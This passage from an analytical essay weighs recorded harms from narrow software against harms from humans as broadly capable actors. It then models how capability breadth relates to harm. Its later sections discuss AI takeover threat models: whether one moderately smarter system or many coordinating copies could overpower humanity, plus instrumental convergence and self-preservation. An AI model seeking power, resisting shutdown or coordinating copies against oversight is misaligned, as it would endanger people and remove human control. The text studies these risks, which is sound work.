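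The worst the software could do was show a wrong balance. Managers, lawyers and judges used that balance to send people to prison, so one could reasonably attribute most of the harm to people. But without the software's output, there would have been no case against most of these defendants.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, worked exactly as officials had specified. The program spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and truthfully report no income from January. The program would assign that person A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and could then issue a demand to repay benefits. People had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips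 several years old.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge put the total of such debts at A$1.76 billion. A royal commission later heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts.

### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems may have contributed to many more deaths than everything in the table, or to hardly any. Each does one job, choosing the posts or videos a user sees, usually by predicting what will hold that person's attention.

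The gravest allegation concerns Myanmar, where posts attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread widely on Facebook before and during the army's 2017 campaign against them. UN investigators conservatively estimated that 10,000 people died in that campaign. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had substantially contributed to the violence by promoting hateful posts. Facebook had already admitted that it did too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. But soldiers did most of the killing, military officers ran some of the propaganda accounts, and hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. There is no way to measure how many deaths a different feed would have prevented.

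Experiments elsewhere give mixed results. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization didn't measurably change. A later experiment on X, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, changed how many hostile political posts people saw and shifted their feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. These results don't establish whether feed algorithms could have a large effect in a country close to mass violence. Any estimate of the largest death toll from a narrow system depends on that question, and the evidence is too weak to settle it.

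### Nuclear false alarms

The narrow systems that could do the most harm, those that warn of missile attacks, have so far killed nobody. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes, though fighter jets had already taken off.

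On June 3, 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip replaced zeros with other digits in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The same thing happened three days later.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. It had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system.

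A warning system of this kind does little more than indicate whether missiles are coming. It could cause so much harm because the people who rely on it control thousands of nuclear weapons and have only minutes to decide. A war could easily have killed more than a million people, which is level 5 on the scale. It is uncertain how close any of these alarms came to starting one, as several more people would have had to accept the warning before anyone launched. The lack of deaths so far is also weak reassurance, for the same reason that ten quiet years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

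Information from outside the faulty system stopped the alarms. In 1979 and 1980 it came from other sensors, and in 1983 it came partly from Petrov's understanding of military strategy, which no satellite program of the time had.

People don't always correct the machine, though. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system had correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but the crew, under the stress of a sea battle, thought it was descending toward them. The large display screens didn't show changes in altitude. The crew of a less computerized ship nearby, the Sides, correctly judged that the plane was no threat. MacKenzie reports that the political scientist Gene Rochlin suggested crews of highly automated ships lose the habit of interpreting the data for themselves.

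### How many people software has killed

Famous accidents are a poor guide to the total number of deaths. In 1994, MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, tried to count every accidental death worldwide up to the end of 1992 in which a computer had played an important part. Most of his cases came from reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann and others had collected in an engineering newsletter. He estimated 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition of a computer-related death could cut the total to near 100, while including unreported cases might double it.

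MacKenzie attributed only 30 of these deaths, under 3%, to software errors, and 28 of the 30 were the soldiers at Dhahran. Physical causes, mostly radio interference, accounted for 48. Nearly all the rest involved people who misunderstood, misused or placed too much trust in a system that was working as designed. Three air disasters, including the loss of the Iranian airliner, caused 816 of the deaths, about three quarters of the total, so one disaster more or fewer would have changed the count substantially.

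MacKenzie found the low number puzzling, because new software nearly always contains errors. The likely explanation was that engineers distrusted computers and kept them away from the most dangerous controls or surrounded them with locks and backups. If so, the count was low because people had given software little authority by 1992, not because software errors are almost harmless. The count was also incomplete because it relied on the English-language press, missed most factory accidents outside Britain and France, and excluded bystanders killed by computerized weapons that worked as intended.

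Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) give a much larger figure in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*. They collected 386,381 English-language news articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch", and a program grouped these into 58,577 stories. The researchers read the articles in 6,705 of the stories and found that 3,977 concerned software. Of these, 47 reported deaths, at least 1,691 in all. They estimated a total of about 15,000 deaths by scaling this up to the roughly 35,000 software stories they thought the full collection contained.

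That scaling probably overestimates the deaths in the stories it covers. The researchers read the stories with six or more articles, plus a random sample of the smaller ones. A plane crash usually gets more than six articles, so the stories they didn't read probably contained fewer deaths on average. Journalists also speculate about causes. One story involved 102 deaths that the Los Angeles Times had linked to sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, and experts still dispute how much software contributed to them. But the search missed every accident that reporters described as a "bug" or an "error" without using the word "glitch".

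News coverage is also a poor guide to severity. Among the 100 most heavily covered stories, Ko and colleagues found only one that reported deaths. The most common consequence across all the stories was delay, usually of hours or days.

Neither count would include many deaths that happen one at a time in hospitals. In *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) estimated that computer problems contribute to 880 deaths a year in England. They started from an American estimate of 440,000 deaths a year involving preventable errors in care, scaled it to the British population to get 88,000, and assumed that computers played a part in 1% of them. If that is right, computer problems would contribute to more deaths in England alone in about 17 years than Ko and colleagues counted worldwide in 32.

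The 1% is a guess, however. In the studies that Thomas and Thimbleby cite, computers were involved in 0.2% to 25% of reported incidents, which would give between 176 and 22,000 deaths a year. The starting figure is uncertain too, since the official British reporting system recorded only 10,800 cases of death or serious harm a year. Thomas and Thimbleby think such systems miss many cases, partly because doctors and nurses are not trained to recognize computer faults. When somebody does notice an error, the usual response is to blame the nurse or doctor.

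Anyone making these counts also has to decide how to treat shared blame. A table of fatal software failures in the trade publication eWeek includes the 159 people who died when an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A jury found the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. One could count all 159 deaths, 17% of them (27), or none, because the software alone would not have caused the crash.

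### Why some failures grew

A fault does more harm when more copies of a system have it, but one copy often can't do much harm. CrowdStrike's fault reached hundreds of thousands of times as many machines as the Therac-25's, but an office computer that won't start rarely injures anyone. Releasing software gradually is an easy way to limit how many copies fail. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of those computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

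Coupling between systems determined how far the damage spread beyond the machine that failed. A radiation machine in Texas could hurt only the patient on its table, whereas a missing address for Amazon's database disabled companies that didn't know they depended on that database. Tight coupling also left Knight's staff only minutes to think, which is partly why they made things worse.

Slow detection also mattered. CrowdStrike knew about its mistake almost at once because crashed computers are obvious. But at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, staff gave about 1,000 cancer patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1991. They were applying a correction by hand without realizing that the planning software, which was working properly, already applied it. Nobody noticed a pattern for nine years, because an underdose leaves no burn and many of the patients would have died anyway.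 MacKenzie cites an official judgment that the error caused tens of deaths rather than hundreds. That is more than the Therac-25 caused, though the Therac-25 is far better known.

In several of the worst cases, someone noticed the fault, but the people in charge trusted the machine. If AECL and the regulators had taken the first Therac-25 patient seriously and withdrawn the machine, they would have prevented five of the six overdoses. Grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash would have saved 157 of the 346 people who died. The Post Office received complaints from sub-postmasters for almost two decades. Each victim looked like an isolated case, and the company that could see all the reports usually had the most to lose by connecting them.

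None of these systems adapted when people tried to stop them. On the last Lion Air flight, MCAS only repeated one action, pushing the nose down more than 20 times, though this may look like the persistence that MIRI attributes to Stockfish. The two switches that had stopped it the day before would have stopped it again. A reboot would have restored the Patriot every time, and the Therac-25's typing bug did not change while a physicist practiced triggering it. Once somebody understands a fault like this, the remedy keeps working, although the system may contain other faults.

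Narrow systems can still be hard to stop in an emergency. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had about six minutes from takeoff, and CrowdStrike's customers needed days to carry out a repair that was simple on any one computer. But the active resistance to stopping faulty systems came from people. AECL's engineers, Boeing's managers and the Post Office's lawyers met each new complaint with a new explanation and kept the systems running long after the first victims had described what was wrong.

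## What humans have done as broadly capable actors

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people on board. The Second World War killed about 73 million, more than 200,000 times as many. That death toll is far into level 5, the top of the severity scale from Saeri and colleagues. Humans are the only broadly capable actors with a long history, so their history is the best evidence of how much harm such actors can do. This evidence is imperfect because people at war use many narrow tools and the most destructive people commanded armies and governments.

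### Wars

Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's conflict data program (*UCDP*, 2026). It was the second deadliest year since the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 of these people, and one-sided violence, such as massacres of civilians, killed about 76,500.

A few enormous wars account for most battle deaths in wars between states, so even a bad year is a poor guide to the long run. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzed the 95 such wars that began from 1823 to 2003. They range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. (The figure of 73 million also includes civilians.) Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to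 *x* to the power −1.53. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, and each tenfold range of sizes accounts for roughly three times as many deaths as the range below it.

Clauset illustrates this with height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law but kept their present average, 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured a few thousand Americans would probably get the average badly wrong. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) found similar patterns in individual events within conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and in attacks by individual terrorist organizations.

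Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate how far the historical record understates the average toll of large conflicts. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. A standard curve fitted to the largest conflicts has an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. So they stretched the scale to put a war that killed everyone at infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. They also scaled every toll up to the world population of 2015. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties after this adjustment, the recorded average is 17.7 million, but they estimate the true average at 36.9 million. The recorded average is too low because the record probably doesn't yet include the worst conflicts that could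 happen.

Many of the old death tolls are very rough. Historians put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, but the real number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis with some conflicts removed and with tolls varied across the historians' range, and the shape of the curve hardly changed. This is good evidence that errors in the data did not produce the curve's shape, but it gives less support for extrapolating from it, because no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, and nobody can check whether the curve holds beyond that.

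Neither analysis provides strong evidence that the absence of a third world war reflects a lower risk of one. Only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, most included a period at least as calm. Under that model, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century, and the present pattern would have to last roughly another 100 years to count as statistical evidence of a change. The model can't rule out a modest change in risk. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, which may have made large wars both less likely and much worse.

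### Famines

Famines have killed about 140 million people since 1870, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. Drought and locusts started some of them, but people caused many of the worst. The foundation's *Who is the World’s Greatest Famine Criminal?* attributes 53 million of the deaths to five rulers: Mao Zedong, Hitler, Stalin, Leopold II of Belgium and Pol Pot. Hitler's government planned to starve at least 20 million people in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Mao's famine was the largest of all, though he didn't organize it to kill people, at least not on that scale.

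The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* puts the famine's death toll at 36 million between 1958 and 1962. Mao wanted China to overtake British industry. Officials pushed peasants into communes, banned private cooking and set people to making steel in backyards. Harvests fell short, but local officials feared punishment and hoped for promotion, so they competed to report enormous ones. The state based its grain quotas on the reported harvests, which often left the people who had grown the grain with nothing. Many officials knew the truth, but none dared to challenge Mao. The leadership began to reverse its policies only in 1961.

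China's campaign to exterminate sparrows disrupted natural pest control and reduced crop yields, according to research by Shaoda Wang presented in VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China’s Great Famine* (2026).

Mao's program resembles the case of Horizon, the Post Office software whose false balances led to sub-postmasters being imprisoned. In both cases, people in authority acted on a wrong number and punished the people who suffered from it. But Horizon could be wrong only about branch accounts. Mao's program changed what people ate, where they worked and which birds they killed, so its errors could add to each other. Mao's authority mattered at least as much as the breadth of his program, since a farmer with the same ideas about steel and sparrows would have ruined only his own farm.

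Famine deaths have fallen sharply since then, from about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 to fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Even without the Great Leap Forward, the earlier period averaged about 940,000 deaths a year, compared with about 170,000 in the later one. Humans did not become less capable after 1970, so broadly capable actors can evidently do much less harm without losing abilities. The World Peace Foundation reports a resurgence in recent years, so the improvement may not last.

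### The effect on other species

Humans have also changed life far outside human society. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the biomass of every major group of living things, measured in tonnes of carbon. They put humans at about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock at 0.1 billion and all wild mammals together at 0.007 billion.

A species' power is better measured by how much it changes other species than by its own biomass. Antarctic krill, a small crustacean, contain about 0.05 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as humans, but they have not driven any other species extinct. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the biomass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before a wave of extinctions that began some 50,000 years ago, and that the biomass of marine mammals has fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level. Plant biomass,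 which makes up most of the biomass on Earth, has roughly halved since before civilization.

The newest estimates, from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025), are in body weight instead of carbon. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals weigh only 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), so their share of mammal biomass has dropped from about half to about 5%. In 1850 African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today. Counts of extinct species miss most of this decline. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their biomass since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have disappeared.

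Estimates for the distant past are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that media and campaigners have largely ignored how uncertain the prehuman figures are. Genetic evidence still supports a large decline. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving species of large animals to reconstruct their past numbers, and estimated that the total abundance of such animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. The timing fits the spread of humans better than it fits changes in climate.

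Hardly any of the people responsible wanted fewer wild mammals. People who clear forests usually want fields, and whaling companies wanted whales to sell, so they would have done better in the long run if more had survived. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* counts 301 land mammal species threatened with extinction by hunting, mostly for food and medicine. These species also face deforestation, expanding farms and competition from livestock. Each hunter or farmer has a small effect, and nobody's accounts include the animals' survival. Russell describes the same mechanism when he warns about what AI goals leave out.

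Humans have caused much wider side effects because they can do so many different things. A beaver's side effects mostly stay near the river, because building dams is most of what it can do to a landscape. Humans found uses for forest, grassland and ocean, so species in all three declined.

Changes in biomass are a better measure of how widely humans have affected the world than of how much harm they have done. The additional livestock fed people, and how bad the loss of wild mammals was depends on how much one values those animals. Billions of people also caused these changes over thousands of years, so the changes can't show what any one broadly capable actor would do.

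### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of breadth

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with apocalyptic beliefs, was a broadly capable actor. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026). Its leader, Shoko Asahara, surrounded himself with doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities. The group ran yoga classes and health food businesses, fielded candidates for parliament in 1990, and made chemical and biological weapons.

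On March 20, 1995, Aum members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. The attack killed 14 people and injured over 6,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Aum killed 27 people in total across more than a dozen attacks, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The subway attack was part of Asahara's plot to hasten Armageddon, and the group fell far short of that aim.

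Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame the programs' shortcomings on unchecked fantasies, ideological rules that the group imposed on itself, and erratic leadership. Aum had people with the skills for many of the separate tasks, but it chose projects badly and its leader kept interfering with them. A better-run group with the same resources might have killed far more people, so Aum's death toll shouldn't be treated as the maximum for such groups.

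The Islamic State had even more resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but it didn't build an effective chemical weapons program. Individuals with expertise don't necessarily kill many people either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to give such people new tools, which is the same concern as the misuse of specialized AI models.

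Most people never try to cause large-scale harm. Nearly every adult can drive a car into a crowd, but almost none do, because they don't want to and because other people would try to stop them or punish them afterwards. Broad capability gives a person many ways to do harm, but large-scale harm also requires a motive, workable judgment and usually help from many other people.

### Harm per actor per year

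Organized violence killed 244,600 people in 2025. In a world of about 8 billion people, that is 0.00003 deaths per person per year, or one for every 33,000 people. The count excludes deaths from ordinary murder, careless driving and famine.

A similar calculation is possible for MCAS, the narrow system that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. The FAA forecast that, if left unrepaired, MCAS would cause over 2,900 deaths in 30 years across a fleet of 4,800 jets. Those jets would accumulate 144,000 years of service, so each copy of MCAS would cause about 0.02 deaths a year, or one death a year for every 50 jets. By this measure, a copy of MCAS is over 600 times as dangerous as a human.

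Using 2025 may understate the harm humans do, because much of the total comes from rare wars. Suppose a war as deadly as the Second World War happens every 161 years, the average interval in Clauset's model for a war with that many battle deaths. It would add an average of about 450,000 deaths a year and nearly triple the human rate, which would still be far below the rate for MCAS. Even the Second World War killed people at a lower rate than MCAS. Cirillo and Taleb give a world population of 2.3 billion for the period, so the war caused about 0.005 deaths per person per year over six years.

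| Actor | Deaths per actor per year | Worst single event |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of MCAS, never repaired | 0.02 (forecast) | 189 people on board one jet |
| A human in 2025 | 0.00003 | |
| A human during the Second World War | 0.005 | About 73 million deaths |

The worst-case comparison gives the opposite result because the average spreads the harm over everyone, including the billions of people who hurt nobody. Every copy of MCAS had the same fault and could kill the people on one plane, and one crash did not cause another. Humans differ enormously in how much they control, and they can recruit each other. A ruler who persuades or frightens millions of people into a war can cause tens of millions of deaths.

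Choosing MCAS also skews the comparison, because it was a defective system known for killing people. Ko and colleagues' rough estimate of 15,000 deaths from software problems between 1980 and 2012 comes to fewer than 500 a year. If the world averaged just 100 million computers in that period, an assumption made only for the arithmetic, each would have caused about 0.000005 deaths a year, a sixth of the human rate in 2025. The ranking per actor therefore depends heavily on which narrow systems one counts. The ranking by worst recorded event does not depend on that choice, although a false missile warning could have changed it by setting off weapons that humans had built and aimed.

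### Intelligence or accumulated culture

People have long disagreed about what gave humans this much influence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who compare humans with bees and beavers, credit general intelligence. Introductions to AI risk often go on to argue that humans triumphed over other species because they were more intelligent, so something more intelligent would triumph over humans.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, Grace (2022) argues that humans owe their power more to shared knowledge and cooperation than to individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because other people made discoveries, shared them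 and built up a store of knowledge, and because banks, messaging and other systems let huge numbers of people work together. Grace cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book on human success as the standard reference for this view. Henrich argues that humans do well mainly because each generation learns from the last, and that people cut off from that inheritance are surprisingly helpless.

The biomass figures offer some support. Wild mammals have lost about 70% of their biomass since 1850, and human brains can't have changed much in that time, so more people, better tools and larger markets must explain nearly all of the loss. The older decline of large animals is harder to interpret. It began when humans lived in small groups without farms or cities, so intelligence alone might explain much of it, but those hunters also had weapons and methods they had learned from each other.

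Comparing humans with other animals can't show whether intelligence or culture explains humans' capacity for harm, because humans have both more intelligence and far more culture. The two also depend on each other, since using accumulated knowledge takes intelligence. Most plausibly, a certain level of general intelligence made accumulated culture possible, and culture and population size then accounted for most of that capacity. Differences in intelligence between people explain little about who does the most damage; Mao, for example, didn't need to be cleverer than the officials who obeyed him.

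The two accounts lead to different expectations about a single AI system. If individual intelligence is the source of power, one system somewhat smarter than any human might soon design better weapons than any government has. Grace thinks this confuses a person with a society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant scientists, working on it. A system twice as smart as any human could buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone else, provided that people let it own or earn anything, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good. It may not get a larger share if its owners collect the pay.

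Grace allows that in a field like mathematics, where a result may depend on the few most capable people, a system slightly better than the best human could overtake all of humanity at once. Systems can also probably get most of humanity's written knowledge from the internet, though they may miss what people learn by living and working together. Grace's argument doesn't rule out a dangerous single system, but it makes a sudden takeover by one only moderately smarter than people look much less likely.

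The cultural account is less reassuring when many copies of an AI system work together. If numbers, shared knowledge and coordination made humans powerful, a large group of AI systems could have all three. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans both at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. MIRI's picture of a small nation of brilliant scientists already describes a society, so the objection about Alice doesn't apply to it. The group's power would depend heavily on its size and on the access people give it, because a thousand copies without money, laboratories or legal rights would still lack much of what makes a human society powerful.

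Unlike the members of a human group, copies of one model might need no persuading, since they would start with the same training and perhaps the same goals. Aum had to find recruits, and Mao had to frighten officials who knew that the harvest reports were false. Copies would probably share the same blind spots too, so a bad plan might meet no objection. Their projects could then fail as foolishly as Aum's did, or they could cause a disaster that a single doubter would have stopped.

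## How breadth of effect grows with breadth of capability

When an actor gains one more skill, its possible effects on the world might grow by a fixed amount, by more than the previous skill added, or by almost nothing. The historical record doesn't easily show which, because human skills, tools and population grew at the same time. Simple mathematical models can at least show which assumptions lead to which answer.

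### Counting plans

Suppose there are *n* skills in the world and every plan needs *k* different ones. An actor can carry out a plan only if it has all *k*. An actor with *b* skills can therefore carry out C(*b*, *k*) of the C(*n*, *k*) possible plans, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 20 skills and five per plan, there are 15,504 possible plans, and an actor with ten skills can carry out 252 of them, or 1.6%. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not based on data.

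| Skills the actor has | Share of one-skill plans | Share of five-skill plans | Share of five-skill plans, with help half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 15 | 75% | 19% | 50% |
| 18 | 90% | 55% | 76% |
| 19 | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each plan needs one skill, the share of plans an actor can carry out grows linearly with the number of skills it has, but when each plan needs five, the last few skills add the most plans. The 11th skill adds 210, one for each way to combine it with four of the ten skills the actor already has. The 20th adds 3,876, because the other four can come from 19 skills. An actor that lacks just one of the 20 skills can carry out only three quarters of all plans.

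The straight line fits ordinary malfunctions, because each added job is one more that the system can fail at, and failing requires no other skill. Deliberate projects with many parts fit the steep curve. If the model is roughly right, breadth of capability matters more for harm that a person or an AI system is working toward than for the kind of failure that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed.

Few actors work entirely alone, though. A head of state who can't fly a plane can still order an air raid. Suppose that whenever an actor lacks a skill, half the time it can hire, persuade or trick somebody else to supply it. With ten skills it can then carry out 22% of the plans on average, and with 15 skills 50%. Going from ten skills to 15 multiplies the share by 12 for an actor working alone, but only about doubles it for an actor with help. If help is available nine times in ten, an actor with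 ten skills can carry out 77% of the plans, slightly more than an actor working alone with 19. An actor's own breadth then matters less, and its access to others matters more.

The share of plans an actor can carry out can also be a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who wants to cause one particular disaster needs only one plan that works. Suppose 100 of the 15,504 plans, picked at random, would all cause it. An actor with ten skills and no help then has about an 81% chance of being able to carry out at least one of them, and an actor with 15 is almost certain to. The probability rises early and then flattens, so the last skills add hardly anything. The shape of the curve therefore depends on whether many plans or only a few would cause the disaster.

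### Weak links

The counting model treats a skill as something an actor either has or lacks. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) allows for degrees of skill. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

Kremer gives each worker a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely. In this model, a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Its expected output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together, so weak work on one task reduces the value of everyone else's work. If quality halves in two tasks, expected output falls by 75%, however many other tasks there are.

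The counting model is the special case in which every *q* is either 0 or 1. More generally, an actor with more skills can complete fewer plans if it is less reliable at each skill. An actor with all 20 skills that succeeds at each 80% of the time would complete about 33% of the five-skill plans on a single attempt, while one with only 18 skills that succeeds at each 99% of the time would complete about 53%.

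Kremer's "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" tries to explain why rich countries are so much richer than poor ones, but its model also fits a complicated attack, in which every task has to go right. An accident, however, can result from a single failure, as when one faulty part destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

The model also suggests why access to others helps so much. Trade lets a country get around its weakest industries, and Kremer argues that restricting it can therefore paralyze production. McDonald's in Russia, for example, couldn't buy good enough beef locally and wasn't allowed to import it, so it had to arrange its own beef production. A firm that does everything itself has more steps where a breakdown can disrupt it.

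Not all work has weak links of this kind. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a "foolproof" sector, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Some harm works the same way. A fraudster who sends a million clumsy emails needs only a few people to believe them, so for this kind of fraud the number of copies of a system matters more than how broadly capable it is.

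It is also unclear how many tasks a plan contains. Kremer gives the example of a waiter, whose work could be counted as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three smaller ones, from taking orders to handling payment, with a quality of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same output in the O-ring model, but the counting model is much more sensitive to how tasks are divided. If each of the 20 skills were split into three, so that a plan needed 15 skills out of 60, an actor with half of the skills could carry out about 0.0003% of the plans instead of 1.6%. The curve would still bend upward, but its exact steepness is unreliable.

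### Empowerment

A good measure of influence wouldn't depend on a list of skills. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one that uses only an agent's possible actions and what the agent can later sense. They wanted to capture what several kinds of advantage have in common. For example, Othello players do better on average when they have more moves available, and money is useful because it gives a person more options.

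They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of actions, and a sensor reading comes out some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information the reading could carry about which actions the agent took:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is the mutual information between them, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

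An agent can press one button on a panel of eight and see which lamp lights. If each button lights a different lamp, the agent can produce eight distinguishable results, so it has three bits of empowerment (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). If the buttons work in pairs that light the same lamp, there are four results and two bits. If no button lights a lamp, empowerment is zero, however many buttons there are.

This measure grows slowly in bits as the number of available actions increases, but the number of distinguishable futures it represents grows much faster. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a newer version of empowerment and gives its upper limit as the number of steps multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With eight actions and ten steps, the limit is 30 bits. Doubling the actions to 16 raises it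 to 40 bits, which corresponds to about 1,000 times as many distinguishable futures.

In the original version of empowerment, the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance and can't react to what happens. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a later version without this restriction. Someone also has to choose how many steps ahead to look.

A bigger limitation for measuring harm is that empowerment counts only results the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the firing, but if the person never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. By the same rule, poisoning a river adds nothing to a factory owner's empowerment if the owner never tests the water. The measure also doesn't depend on whether results matter to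 anyone. An agent in a dark place gains empowerment if it can make a flash it can see, even a useless one.

Empowerment also does not depend on how clever the agent is. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of a body and its surroundings, and notes that a particular controller may achieve less than the full capacity. In the imaginary city waterworks, the simple dosing program and the most advanced general AI system would have the same empowerment if they had the same pumps and sensors. Empowerment is therefore closer to a measure of how much authority an agent has been granted than of how broad its capabilities are.

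### Power as the ability to reach goals

Another approach, instrumental convergence, starts from goals. It holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and more resources, help with a very wide range of final aims, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012, and Krakovna's argument about self-preservation relies on it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the idea into theorems.

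They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to another, possibly with an element of chance. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is how well a perfect agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

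POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the highest total reward the agent could get for a given goal. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *m* options the power is *m*/(*m* + 1), so ten options give 0.91 and 20 give 0.95. Extra options soon add very little, the opposite of what happens in the counting model. This is partly because no state can be worth more than 1. If a few states were worth a thousand times as much as the rest, extra options would go on adding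 power for longer.

The theorems concern what most goals favor, under an unusual definition of "most". Reassigning a goal's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of shuffled goals. An action tends to be optimal if, for any starting goal, at least as many of the shuffled goals favor it as favor the alternative.

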